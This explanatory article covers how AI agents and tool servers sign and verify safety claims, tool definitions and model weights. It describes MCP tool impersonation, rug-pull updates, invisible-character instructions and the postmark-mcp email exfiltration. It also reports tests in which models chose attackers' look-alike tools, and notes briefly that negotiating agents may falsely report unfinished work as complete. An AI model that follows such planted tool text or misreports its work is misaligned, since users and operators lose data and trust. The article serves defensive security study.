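# Attestation and provenance of safety claims exchanged between AI components at run time

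## What is a runtime safety claim, and why does its origin matter?

A runtime safety claim is a machine-readable statement about the safety of one component of an AI system, which another component receives while the system is running and may act on. Components can be models, agents, tool servers or other services. Engineers have usually chosen and tested a software system's components before releasing it, but AI agents can add components during a task. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with a tool, and uses the result to plan the next step. It can use a tool, or hand work to another agent, that its own developers and operators have not examined.

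Two protocols make such encounters possible. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an AI application ask a server which tools it offers and then call them. A translation server might list a tool named "translate_document", with a plain-language description and the input format. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other and assign each other tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file with its identity, skills and address. A translation agent's card might list "legal texts, Hungarian to English" as a skill. Under both protocols, the component's own operator writes the description. Operators can sign agent cards, which helps establish who wrote them but not whether they are accurate.

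Suppose a law firm's agent is coordinating the paperwork for a merger and needs forty Hungarian contracts translated into English. It finds a translation service in a directory, and the service tells it that "this service does not pass your documents to third parties". If that claim is false, uploading the contracts could breach the firm's duty of confidentiality, so the agent needs answers to four questions before it uploads anything.

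1. Who said so? The line could come from the company that runs the service, from an auditor, from the directory, or from an intruder who edited the entry last night.
2. About which artefact? The author may have had in mind one version of the program, one language model behind it, or the company's general practice.
3. Is that artefact what answers now? The operator may have replaced the program since, or another server may be answering at the same address.
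4. Is the statement true?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. An honest operator can sign an accurate statement about last month's version while this month's version handles the contracts. Some trust systems deliberately separate authorship from truth. *Certificate Linking and Caching for Logical Trust* (2017) describes one such system, SAFE. Every SAFE certificate uses the word "says" to attribute its content to an authenticated speaker, and each receiver interprets that content under its own local rules. If a certificate read "the operator says that no third party sees the documents", the law firm's agent could conclude only that the operator said it, unless the firm had written a rule accepting the operator's word on confidentiality.

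Truth is the hardest of the four to establish from inside a computer. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on commitments that bind AI agents, gives the example of a system that records a payment as within budget, although the record cannot show whether the service charged extra fees. A mathematical proof covers the recorded state, but whether the record matches the world depends on further assumptions about the software that writes it and acts on it. The translation service has the same weakness, since its log could show no outgoing transfers while a nightly backup copies every contract to another company's storage.

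### Conditional safety certificates

The idea that machines might exchange safety claims when they connect is older than language-model agents. It comes from the engineering of tractors, cars and medical devices that connect in the field in combinations no manufacturer can test beforehand. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) traces it to the computer scientist John Rushby, who proposed applying development-time analysis techniques at run time and certifying the system just in time. In 2013 Schneider and Trapp showed how to implement a version of this with what they named conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts.

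A ConSert lists the safety properties a component guarantees and the conditions attached to each guarantee. A condition can be a demand, which is a safety property that another component must provide. It can also be a runtime evidence, a yes-or-no check that the machines carry out at run time, such as whether two supposedly independent channels share no part. These checks are needed because a combination of safe components can still be unsafe.

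Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, work through a farm example that they first published in 2015. A farmer couples a round baler to a tractor, and the baler takes over the tractor's speed and steering. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while somebody is near it. Close to housing, where bystanders are more likely, the protection against this must reach level d of the agricultural safety standard; elsewhere the lower level c is enough. The baler's ConSert therefore offers three guarantees. The top one allows full automation, the middle one allows it only in certain areas (which a satellite position and an annotated map could identify), and the default, which holds under any conditions, rules out automated steering and automated starts from a standstill.

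Each guarantee has a deliberately simple Boolean function f: {0,1}ᵏ → {0,1}, whose k inputs are the demands and runtime evidences and whose output is whether the guarantee holds. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) describes the evaluation, which starts with the components that depend on no others. Each component first checks an invariant, a set of conditions common to all its guarantees except the default, and then tries its guarantees from best to worst. It passes the first guarantee that holds, or the default if none does, to the component that depends on it. To check a demand, a component compares it with the other side's guarantee by type, parameters and integrity level. For example, a tractor might demand that acceleration commands stay within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value. The machines repeat the evaluation whenever their combination changes.

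A ConSert for the translation service might guarantee that no third party receives the document if it has fewer than fifty pages, because the operator sends longer documents to a subcontractor. For a longer contract, the service would fall back to a weaker guarantee that names the subcontractor.

Trapp compares this design with having machines do more of the safety reasoning at run time, even a new hazard analysis. He prefers certificates because human experts keep most of the responsibility and regulators are more likely to accept them, though he calls this a qualitative estimate made without practical experience. However, certificates cover only situations that the designers foresaw. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) argues that guarantees alone are not enough to infer assurance at run time, and that systems should also exchange the argument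 behind them. Trapp sees leaving out the argument as an advantage, because companies can then connect their machines without disclosing how each assured its own. That advantage is smaller between parties that don't know each other, because a receiver that can't see the reasoning can judge a claim only by who issued it.

### From accredited manufacturers to strangers

In the ConSerts literature, trust in the certificates came from institutions outside the machines. According to Schneider and colleagues, safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies issue a ConSert after a strict manual check of the safety argument. Their paper describes no signature that would let a tractor tell a genuine certificate from a forged one. Trapp, however, includes among the runtime evidences a check that accredited authorities issued the certificates of all the machines involved.

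The industry supplied the rest of the arrangement. A shared standard, ISOBUS in farming, defines what each service does, and the certificates build on those definitions. Trapp accepts that ConSerts therefore cannot safely integrate systems outside the common standard. The farm example also assumes that manufacturers have agreed that whoever makes the application is responsible for the whole combination. A position paper by Schneider, Becker and Trapp (2011) discussed extending the approach beyond safety to trust more broadly.

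An agent that picks a translation service from an open directory has no accrediting body, common standard or liability agreement to rely on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the rules the interacting agents share. Where one organisation runs every agent, trust follows from provenance. Where several organisations join a common framework, as with the farm machines, the framework mediates trust. In open environments, trust is "verified or absent". In mid-2026, the organisations consulted for the study mostly ran internal assistants or tightly limited customer-facing agents and rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, so the law firm's agent is somewhat ahead of common practice.

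Their study gives several reasons to trust a stranger's claim less. An agent bargaining for its owner may misstate its position, for instance by reporting an unfinished job as complete, and researchers have observed bad-faith bargaining in simulations. Dismissal and liability do not deter software agents, whose identities can be short-lived, and a record of past conduct helps only if an agent cannot come back under a new name. Organisations can also use the same format but mean different things by the same words. Reid and colleagues mention fields labelled "deadline" and "authorised". The term "third parties" is at least as ambiguous, since the translation company may not count the cloud provider that hosts its servers.

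Recent work on language-model agents builds the missing check into the system itself. *CONTINUITY* (2026) sets conditions under which security guarantees carry through a chain of components. One condition is that each component's requirements match guarantees established earlier in the chain, which is close to what a ConSert does. Authenticated origin, which the farm machines could leave to accrediting bodies, is listed before this one. Another condition ties a permission to one exact action, including the tool's manifest (the structured list that describes the tool), the destination and the parameters, so that an agent cannot use a permission for one tool on another.

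### The parts of a claim

A claim such as "this service does not pass your documents to third parties" leaves out most of what a receiver needs. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a software engineering conference keynote, Shaw (2026) proposes a fuller format for recording what people know about a piece of software. Her "credentials" are sets of entries, each with an attribute, value, credibility and provenance. In her example, the attribute is latency, the delay before a program responds. One entry gives the requirement, at most 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. Another gives a benchmark result of 8±2 milliseconds with high credibility, and a third gives an observed 9±5 milliseconds with low credibility. Keeping these entries together lets a reader see where each figure came from and whether the sources agree.

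Shaw was writing about software assurance in general, and a claim exchanged between parties that don't know each other needs more. The clearest difficulty is the credibility field. Colleagues on one engineering team can fill it in for each other, but the translation company will rate its own claim "high". The receiver has to judge credibility itself from the issuer's identity and the kind of evidence, so it must be able to verify the issuer. Shaw's four fields also have no separate place for conditions, which ConSerts supply, or for an expiry date. A claim that a relying component (the one deciding whether to act on it) can check would have about six parts.

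| Part | Example for the translation service | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Version 3.2 of the program, identified by its digest | The statement ends up attached to a different program |
| Property | Disclosure of submitted documents to third parties, cloud hosts included | The two sides understand the words differently |
| Value | None | The receiver cannot compare the claim with its own limit |
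| Conditions | Documents under fifty pages | The receiver relies on the claim where it does not hold |
| Issuer | The audit firm that reviewed the program, with its signature | Anybody can write the claim |
| Validity period | 1 October to 31 December 2026 | The claim outlives the facts |

### Digests, signatures and the keys behind them

The subject and issuer entries depend on a few standard cryptographic tools. One is the digest, a short fingerprint of a file or message that changes if any byte changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. The audit firm quotes the translation program's digest to identify exactly which program it reviewed.

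A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. The audit firm signs its claim with a key it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the translation company later changes "fifty pages" to "five hundred", the check fails.

That leaves open whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to a name, and a certificate authority is an organisation that checks applicants and issues certificates. A browser relies on a certificate whenever it opens a bank's website. The chain of certificates ends at the trust root, which is the set of keys that a relying component accepts in advance, together with the kinds of statement it accepts from each. The law firm might accept the audit firm's key for statements on confidentiality and reject it for statements on translation quality.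 Road vehicles that exchange safety messages have a similar arrangement. According to *establishing safety and trust in the v2x ecosystem*, a page by the consultancy msg, top-level authorities publish signed lists of trusted root certificate authorities, which issue certificates to vehicles and traffic lights and can revoke them before they expire.

Authorities can make mistakes, and thieves can steal their signing keys. A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect later changes to entries. Certificate authorities log the website certificates they issue, so a bank can notice a certificate that someone else obtained in its name. A similar log of safety claims would let the audit firm look for claims issued in its name that it never made.

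### Signed statements and remote attestation

A signature ties a claim to its issuer, and it stays valid even if the claim stops being true. If an audit firm signs a claim about a translation company's program on Monday and the company installs a new program on Thursday, the signature still verifies on Friday. Including a digest of the audited program in the claim helps only if the agent relying on it can find out which program is answering. The agent can't establish this by asking the service, since a dishonest service can return the old digest.

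Remote attestation addresses that gap. It is evidence about the code loaded on a device, usually code inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host machine cannot read or alter. The evidence includes a digest of the loaded code, and the device's hardware or platform signs it with a key that the translation company's program does not control. It contains no judgement about third parties. The law firm's agent would therefore need both attestation to identify the program and a signed claim from somebody who examined that program. The claim would cover only what that person examined. A review of the program's code, for example, would not catch an employee who copies finished translations from the storage server.

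## How are tool descriptions signed, and what do the signatures cover?

An AI application learns what a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server offers by sending it a tools/list request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool. According to the protocol's *Tools* page, in the revision of 28 July 2026, a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for the parameters the tool accepts and, optionally, a display title, icons, a schema for the results and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The translation service might send the name "translate_document", a schema with the parameters "document" and "target language", and the description "Translates legal texts from Hungarian into English and does not pass them to third parties". The language model uses this text to choose a tool. The format has no field for a signature, so nothing in the definition shows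 who wrote it.

The list can also change at any time. A server should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, and a reply can state how long clients may reuse the list (five minutes in the page's example). To use a tool, the application sends a separate request with the tool's name and arguments. That request does not identify the definition the application read earlier, so if the definition changes in between, the call will still go through as long as the arguments fit. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision stopped servers from giving different connections different lists, though the list may still depend on the caller's permissions.

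Annotations are the closest thing MCP has to safety claims. Four of them are yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with anything outside its own environment. If a server sends no hints, the client should assume the worst on all four. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol's official blog (2026) explains that the operator of an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a hint it can't trust. In practice, the post reports, most clients treat installing a server as trusting it and make no finer distinctions.

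A signature would at least show who set the hints, but the Model Context Protocol had not adopted one by 28 November 2026. On that date, its index of enhancement proposals contained no accepted or final proposal with tool signing in its title. Five proposals for new annotations were open in March, including one for a "trusted" hint, but none was about signatures. The signing designs come from outside the protocol. *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft from January, adds a field to the tool definition for a signature that a client can check offline. ETDI, MCPS and attested tool-server admission are more elaborate.

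### Impersonated tools and changed tools

These designs respond to two problems, the first of which is impersonation. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a hypothetical document scanner called "SecureDocs Scanner" from a reputable company. An attacker sets up another MCP server and copies the scanner's name, description, schema and company name. A client connected to both servers shows two identical entries, or merges them and may keep the wrong one. If the attacker's copy is used, the user's documents go to the attacker, whose tool reports that it found no personal data. *ETDI* calls this tool poisoning, but other authors use that term for a different attack, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the language model.

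The other problem is the rug pull, in which a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. In one example, a user allows a "Daily Wallpaper" tool to use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider, or an intruder on the provider's server, alters the tool so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. Clients usually remember an approval by the tool's name, so the user isn't asked to approve the change.

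Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested impersonation on five language models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7 Max. They connected each to a legitimate server, whose tool fetched and stored a dataset, and to an attacker's server. The attacker could not touch the client, the model, the network or the legitimate server, and controlled only how its own tool presented itself. The researchers varied three things:

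- the name, which was either an exact copy or unrelated to the task;
- the description, which was unrelated, copied, or reworded to sound more authoritative;
- the schema, which either accepted the arguments the task needed or did not.

That gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions of the attacker's tool. In each trial, the model chose the attacker's tool (A), chose the legitimate one (L), asked for clarification (C), or ran nothing (F). The violation rate is A / (A + L + C + F).

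Attacker tools that bore little resemblance to the legitimate one were mostly harmless. The models failed most often when the attacker's tool had an identical name, a fitting description and a compatible schema. An authoritative description and a compatible schema could mislead them even when the name was different. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often chose the attacker's tool without asking, Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked which provider the user meant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did both. Adding more attacker tools led to more wrong choices or more questions. Anbiaee and colleagues do not count a question as a success for the attacker, but they still treat it as a security concern because the client could not choose the right provider by itself.

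A client sees a tool's name, description, schema and other metadata, but it also needs the provider's verified identity. A signature can supply that identity, but an attacker can sign a competing tool with its own key. Both tools then carry valid signatures, and the model will still choose between them by name and description unless the client first uses the verified identities to narrow the choice. The MCP specification suggests that clients distinguish tools with the same name by adding a server identifier before the name. It warns against using the server's own stated name as the identifier, since two servers can use the same name.

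### ETDI: a signed and versioned definition

ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is the design that Bhatt and colleagues propose against both problems. It works as follows.

1. The provider gives clients its public key, for example through a trusted registry or bundled with the application.
2. The provider writes a definition with the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions, and signs all of it.
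3. The client checks the signature with the claimed provider's public key before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, display a warning or refuse to call it.
4. The client looks up what the user approved earlier. It asks for approval if the tool is new or has a higher version number. If the version is the same but the digest of the definition differs, the client logs possible tampering and asks again. If the version is lower than the approved one, a policy decides whether to allow, warn or block.
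5. After approval, the client stores the tool's identifier, version, digest and permissions for the next comparison.

If the translation company changes "does not pass them to third parties" to "may share them with selected partners", the digest no longer matches, and the law firm's client asks for approval before the next contract goes out. Step 4 still detects the edit if the company leaves the version number unchanged to avoid attention.

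Step 3 is weaker than it looks because its protection depends on how clients obtain keys and match them to provider names. Bhatt and colleagues correctly argue that an attacker can't forge a provider's signature without stealing its key. But an attacker could register a similar company name and sign under that. The client would report a valid signature, and the user would have to notice that it came from the wrong provider. In a second version of ETDI, an identity provider, a service that vouches for accounts, issues a signed token naming the tool and its version, and clients accept tokens only from identity providers they trust. This makes the identity provider responsible for checking names.

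Re-approval also requires someone to be available to approve. Bhatt and colleagues list the burden on users as one of the design's challenges, and the MCP blog reports that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmation requests as friction. An agent that works through forty contracts overnight has nobody to ask, so it needs a rule set in advance. The cautious rule is to stop using any tool whose definition has changed. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI is feasible, but they base their argument for its security on the design and report no tests against attacks.

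### MCPS: signed definitions and signed messages

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) covers the messages as well as the tool definitions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF listed the first version, posted in March 2026, as an individual submission that no part of the organisation sponsored. The second version is dated 21 August. Sharif works for a security company, CyberSecAI, and cites a scan of 518 MCP servers in production, 41% of which required no authentication.

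Under MCPS, a tool's author signs the definition, and the client pins it by storing its digest under the server's address and the tool's name. On each later connection, the client verifies the signature and compares the new digest with the pinned one. If they differ, it warns the user, rejects the tool or accepts the change, depending on its settings. MCPS has five trust levels, from 0 (no checks) to 4. By default, the client warns the user at levels 1 and 2 and rejects the tool at levels 3 and 4, the only levels at which definitions must be signed.

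The client pins whatever it receives on first contact, so pinning can't show whether the tool was malicious from the start. An agent that meets a new service during a task always has this problem. The definition can also include the author's web address, and the client should then check that the tool comes from that address. Otherwise an attacker could serve someone else's signed definition from its own server and receive the documents that users send to the tool.

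Separately, each side signs every message it sends, together with the time and a random number used only once. By default the receiver rejects messages more than five minutes old, with a minute's allowance for inaccurate clocks, and any message whose random number it has seen before, so an eavesdropper can't resend an old one. The law firm could also use a signed reply later to show that the translation service's key had signed it.

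However, MCPS does not fit the current protocol. During MCP's opening "initialize" handshake, the two sides agree to use MCPS. Both then sign a digest of the exchange so that an attacker can't remove the security option without being noticed. The July revision of MCP abolished the handshake, according to *MCP 2026-07-28*, a summary by the software company noze. The August draft of MCPS still relies on the handshake, and its examples use a protocol version from March 2025.

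### Canonical serialisation and the signed fields

All of these designs sign bytes, but the tools exchange data in JSON, a text format in which the same content can be written in many ways. A program may put "name" before or after "description", or add spaces, which changes the digest but not the meaning. In Sharif's example, JavaScript writes the value 1.0 as 1, while Python writes it as 1.0. A client in one language would then reject a genuine signature made in the other.

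Canonical serialisation solves this by fixing one form for any given content. The signer and the verifier each convert the definition to that form before computing the digest. MCPS uses the published JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts field names, removes spaces between elements, writes special characters in the shortest way and prescribes the format of numbers. The order in which a server sends the fields then doesn't affect the digest, but changing one letter of the description does.

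Sharif describes the MCPS signature as covering the full tool object, but the object that the tool's author signs has only four fields: the name, the description, the input schema and the author's address. He is right that the description has to be included, since attackers mostly hide their instructions there. The annotations, the title and the output schema are missing. A server could therefore change a tool's hint from "destructive" to "read-only" without invalidating the author's signature or changing the pinned digest. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then let the tool delete files without asking the user. The signature on the message does cover the annotations, but the server creates a new one for every reply, so it doesn't show that the tool's author agreed to them.

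The signed fields also don't include a version number or signing date. A server can send an older definition that the author has since corrected, and the signature will still verify. A client that has pinned the newer definition will notice a difference but can't tell from the signed content which is older. ETDI signs the version number for this reason.

A reasonable rule is that the signature should cover everything the model reads and everything the client bases a decision on. For an MCP tool, that means every field of the definition, the server's address, a version and, for any important claim, an expiry date. Signing each tool separately still leaves the list of tools unsigned, so a server can add or withhold a tool without breaking any signature. This matters because a tool's risk can depend on what else is in the session. According to the MCP blog, a tool for searching email is neither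 safe nor dangerous by itself, but it becomes dangerous in a session that also gives the agent untrusted text to read and a way to send data out.

Signing the exact text still does not ensure that a person sees everything the model receives. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in computer text, includes characters that are invisible on screen. A provider could use them to add an instruction after "Translates legal texts from Hungarian into English". The person approving the tool would see only that sentence, but the model would also receive the instruction, and the signature would be valid because the provider signed both. Canonical serialisation does not remove these characters. Persian and several Indian scripts use some of them in normal spelling, so a client would do better to make them visible to the person approving the tool than to reject every definition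 that contains them.

### Attested tool-server admission

In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) starts with the server rather than the tool, asking whether an organisation has authorised a given server to handle data of a given sensitivity, and which of the server's tools the organisation's agents may use. Metere works for Enclawed LLC, which makes the agent software that includes this system, so both the design and its evaluation come from the vendor.

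The server publishes a small signed file, which Metere calls a clearance assertion, at a fixed address on its own site. The file gives the server's identity, publisher, version and data clearance level, the key that signed the file and, optionally, the web addresses from which it is valid. By default, the clearance levels rise from public (0) through internal (1), confidential (2) and restricted (3) to two higher ones. A server with clearance s may handle data that requires level r if rank(s) ≥ rank(r). A hospital or a bank can use its own names for the levels without changing the comparison.

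Metere's trust root lists which of these levels each key may be used to sign. The law firm might accept a directory's key for levels up to internal and an audit firm's key up to restricted. If the translation service then presented an assertion for restricted data signed by the directory, the client would refuse the connection, even though the signature is genuine, because the directory has no authority at that level. The client also checks that the signer's key has not expired, that the level is high enough for the task, and that the file comes from one of the addresses it lists, if it lists any. The strict version of the product locks the trust root at startup so that nobody can add a signer while the software is running.

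Admitting a server doesn't admit all its tools. For each server, the operator keeps an allowlist of exact tool names, and the software blocks calls to any other tool before sending anything over the network. Metere built the system so that Enclawed's agent could use Google's Gmail server. The agent can list labels, search messages and create drafts. If hidden text in an email causes the model to call a tool named "delete_everything", the software blocks the call even if the server offers that tool. A permissive version runs the same checks on servers but reports a failure as a warning and lets the application decide whether to continue.

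This protects against the misbinding that Anbiaee and colleagues measured, which a signed description does not, because the software can't call a server that isn't in the operator's registry. An attacker's server would have to get onto the registry before its tempting descriptions could do any harm. The drawback is that the agent can't use new services as soon as it finds them. The law firm's agent, for example, couldn't use a newly discovered translation service until somebody at the firm had added it.

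Metere tested the system in three ways. All 48 tests in the main suite passed, including 20 that simulate attacks. The tests include 31 altered tool names, all of which were refused, and 14 clearance assertions. The software accepted the two valid assertions and rejected the 12 invalid ones. Writing the tests exposed a fault in an earlier version, which did not check whether an assertion belonged to the server presenting it.

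In a larger test, Llama 3.2, a small open language model, spent 1,500 rounds inventing tool names that might get past the allowlist and another 1,500 forging assertions. It produced 27,025 different names, including 393 with look-alike, invisible or direction-reversing characters, and 14,378 different forged assertions. The software refused them all and sent nothing over the network for the refused names. Metere also ran the agent against Google's live Gmail server, where the software let an approved tool through and blocked one that was not on the allowlist.

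The test of 41,403 attempts is good evidence that the code has no obvious bug, but little evidence about anything else. The software compares tool names exactly, and the model did not have the private key it would need to sign a forgery, so a correct implementation would refuse every attempt, as Metere himself notes. The live run used Enclawed's locally signed description of the Gmail connection because Google publishes no clearance assertion. None of the reported tests had an admitted server misuse an approved tool, a risk Metere explicitly leaves to other safeguards.

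His assertion also does not cover the text of a tool's description or its schema. If the operator has allowed "create_draft", the server can rewrite that tool's definition after admission and keep its clearance. Metere proposes that a separate monitor record each definition when the client first sees it and compare later ones with it, much as an MCPS client does with its pinned digests. He writes that he has not yet submitted the specification to MCP's maintainers, although his acknowledgements cite a companion proposal numbered 2809. The November index does not list it among the accepted and final proposals.

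| Design | What the issuer signs | What the client compares it with | What can change without a new signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI (Bhatt and colleagues) | The definition, with its version and permissions | The version and digest the user approved | The server's code |
| MCPS (Sharif) | The tool's name, description, input schema and author's address; separately, every message | The digest from first contact | Annotations, title, output schema and the server's code |
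| Attested admission (Metere) | The server's identity, clearance level and, optionally, its addresses | The trust root, the required level and the tool allowlist | Tool definitions and the server's code |

### Changed code behind an unchanged definition

The server's code appears in every row of the last column. In Bhatt and colleagues' account of the wallpaper example, the provider changes the program but still calls it version 1.0, to avoid a new request for approval. If the provider also leaves the definition alone, a client using ETDI will find a valid signature, the same version number and the same digest, and will run the tool without asking for approval again. As an optional remedy, ETDI lets the definition include a digest of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives, so a change in the contract forces a new version. But a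 program can change without changing its contract. For example, a translation service could start keeping a copy of every document while accepting the same requests and returning the same translations.

Permissions can help when the tool runs on the user's own machine. If the computer enforces the wallpaper tool's two approved permissions, the altered program can't open the documents folder. The law firm can't restrict a remote service this way, because the contract has already left the firm by the time the service handles it. The firm would need evidence about the code the service is running, which remote attestation is meant to provide.

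A real case from September 2025 combined impersonation with a rug pull. The company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package on the public software registry npm, was secretly copying its users' emails to an outside address. The package let AI agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, but Postmark had not published it. Its developer had released fifteen versions that worked as expected before version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied every message to an extra recipient.

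A signature could have stopped the impersonation, because a client that accepted Postmark tools only if Postmark's own key had signed them would have refused the package from its first version. But a signature would have changed little for users who knowingly accepted an independent developer's package. The developer could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as version 1.0.15, and the new line required no change to the tool's name, description or parameters. MCPS would have found the same digest as before. ETDI would have asked for approval again only if the developer had also raised the version number in the tool's definition, and the user would then have seen the same description. An allowlist would have let the call through, since sending email was the tool's purpose.

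Limits on where the program could send data would probably have missed the theft too, because the stolen copies left through Postmark itself, in the same request that sent the legitimate message. The MCP blog recommends network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, when a user needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data. Because this package ran on users' own systems, they could have stayed on a version whose code they had checked, identified by its digest, and compared the code before each update. Users of a remote server can't do this, because its operator can replace the program without sending them anything to compare.

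## What does a signature on a model's weights establish?

The translation service probably runs on a language model that another company trained. The model's largest files hold the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Smaller files hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works with. Altering the weights can change the model's behaviour. Mihai Maruseac explains in OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that nobody can tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights. The translation company can at least find out who published the files and whether they have changed since.

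The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). A valid OMS signature establishes that the holder of a particular key or account signed a particular set of files, and that the verifier's files match them.

### From files to a signed manifest

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the OMS format, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) goes through each of the layers.

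1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest. The manifest follows in-toto, an existing format for statements about software.
3. It signs the whole manifest and puts the manifest and the signature into one envelope.
4. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates, and saves everything as a separate file next to the model. The model's own files stay as they were.

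To verify, the user tells the program whose signature to expect. The program checks that the signature is valid and belongs to that signer, recomputes the digests from the files on disk, and compares them with those in the manifest.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but as Red Hat points out, somebody could then combine signed files from different versions. A single signed manifest covering all the files prevents this. It also lets a computer hash several files at once, which matters when the weights take up more than a hundred gigabytes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

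Suppose the translation company downloads a model of three files, and somebody has changed one byte of the weights. With made-up digests, cut to eight characters, the comparison looks like this:

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the file on disk |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4e1b07c9 | 4e1b07c9 |
| tokenizer.json | a93f52d0 | a93f52d0 |
| model.safetensors | 7c20e8b4 | d15a963f |

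The signature on the manifest is still valid, but the third digest doesn't match, so the program rejects the whole model. In a similar test in April 2025, Red Hat engineers signed an IBM model, deleted the configuration file and verified the model again. The tool returned "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch", without identifying the missing file. Comparing digests also can't show whether a change matters, because any edit, harmless or dangerous, produces a wrong digest.

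If an attacker alters the weights and updates the digest in the manifest to match, the manifest's signature no longer verifies. If the attacker then signs the new manifest with another key, the signature is valid but comes from the wrong signer, and the user can detect this only by knowing which signer to expect.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

A publisher can sign with a bare key, a self-signed certificate, or a certificate from a certificate authority, which may be the company's own. All three require the publisher to keep a private key safe for months or years. The project therefore recommends Sigstore, a signing service that replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how signing works.

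1. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at GitHub, or the training system identifies itself automatically. The account provider issues a token that names the account or system.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's public transparency log.
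4. The publisher distributes the certificate and a proof of the log entry with the model.

The certificate soon expires, but the signature remains usable because the log entry shows when the model was signed. The company can also watch the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

To check a Sigstore signature, the user supplies an account name and the provider that vouches for it, but OMS doesn't establish which account is the right one. Users of ordinary certificates similarly need to know which certificate to trust. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NVIDIA's own catalogue service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three, so a careful user would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier visit.

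### Adoption since 2025

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). It published the format as a separate specification in June so that programmers could write compatible tools in languages other than Python. Version 1.1 followed around October 2025 and added support for keys on hardware devices such as USB security keys. In July 2026 version 1.2 was still to come, according to the OpenSSF podcast.

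NVIDIA reports that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't protect against tampering between training and signing. One of NVIDIA's examples of the "Signed" badge is on a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature there shows which files NVIDIA published, but not that Meta released the same ones.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried a different arrangement. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and shows visitors whether the signature is valid. By July 2026, Maruseac was saying that Kaggle already signed models at upload. This ties a model to an account, which may not belong to the company in the model's name. Maruseac mentions that several accounts on Hugging Face,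 the largest open model site, offer "Llama" models. One is Meta's, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a model's name doesn't prove who made it. Under Kaggle's scheme, all of these models could carry valid signatures, each from its own uploader.

In April 2026 the certificate authority DigiCert (2026) announced a product for signing and checking models, but offered it only as a preview.

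Nobody appears to have published a count of models with OMS signatures, or of users who verify those signatures. The nearest figures are older and concern signed commits, which show who made a change to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%, in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face did not reveal its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own verification result for each signature.

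Kliukovkin (2026) writes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that operators who download models to run them still have to set up verification by hand. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and similar frameworks for loading and running models will one day reject a model whose signature fails verification.

### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Many users run modified copies of a model rather than the files its developer signed. Some run a quantised copy, with its weights rounded, for example from 16 bits each to about 4, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Others run a fine-tuned copy, trained further on specialised data such as legal translations. Either process changes the weights file and therefore its digest, so the developer's signature does not verify for the copy. CoSAI says that whoever makes such a copy must sign it anew.

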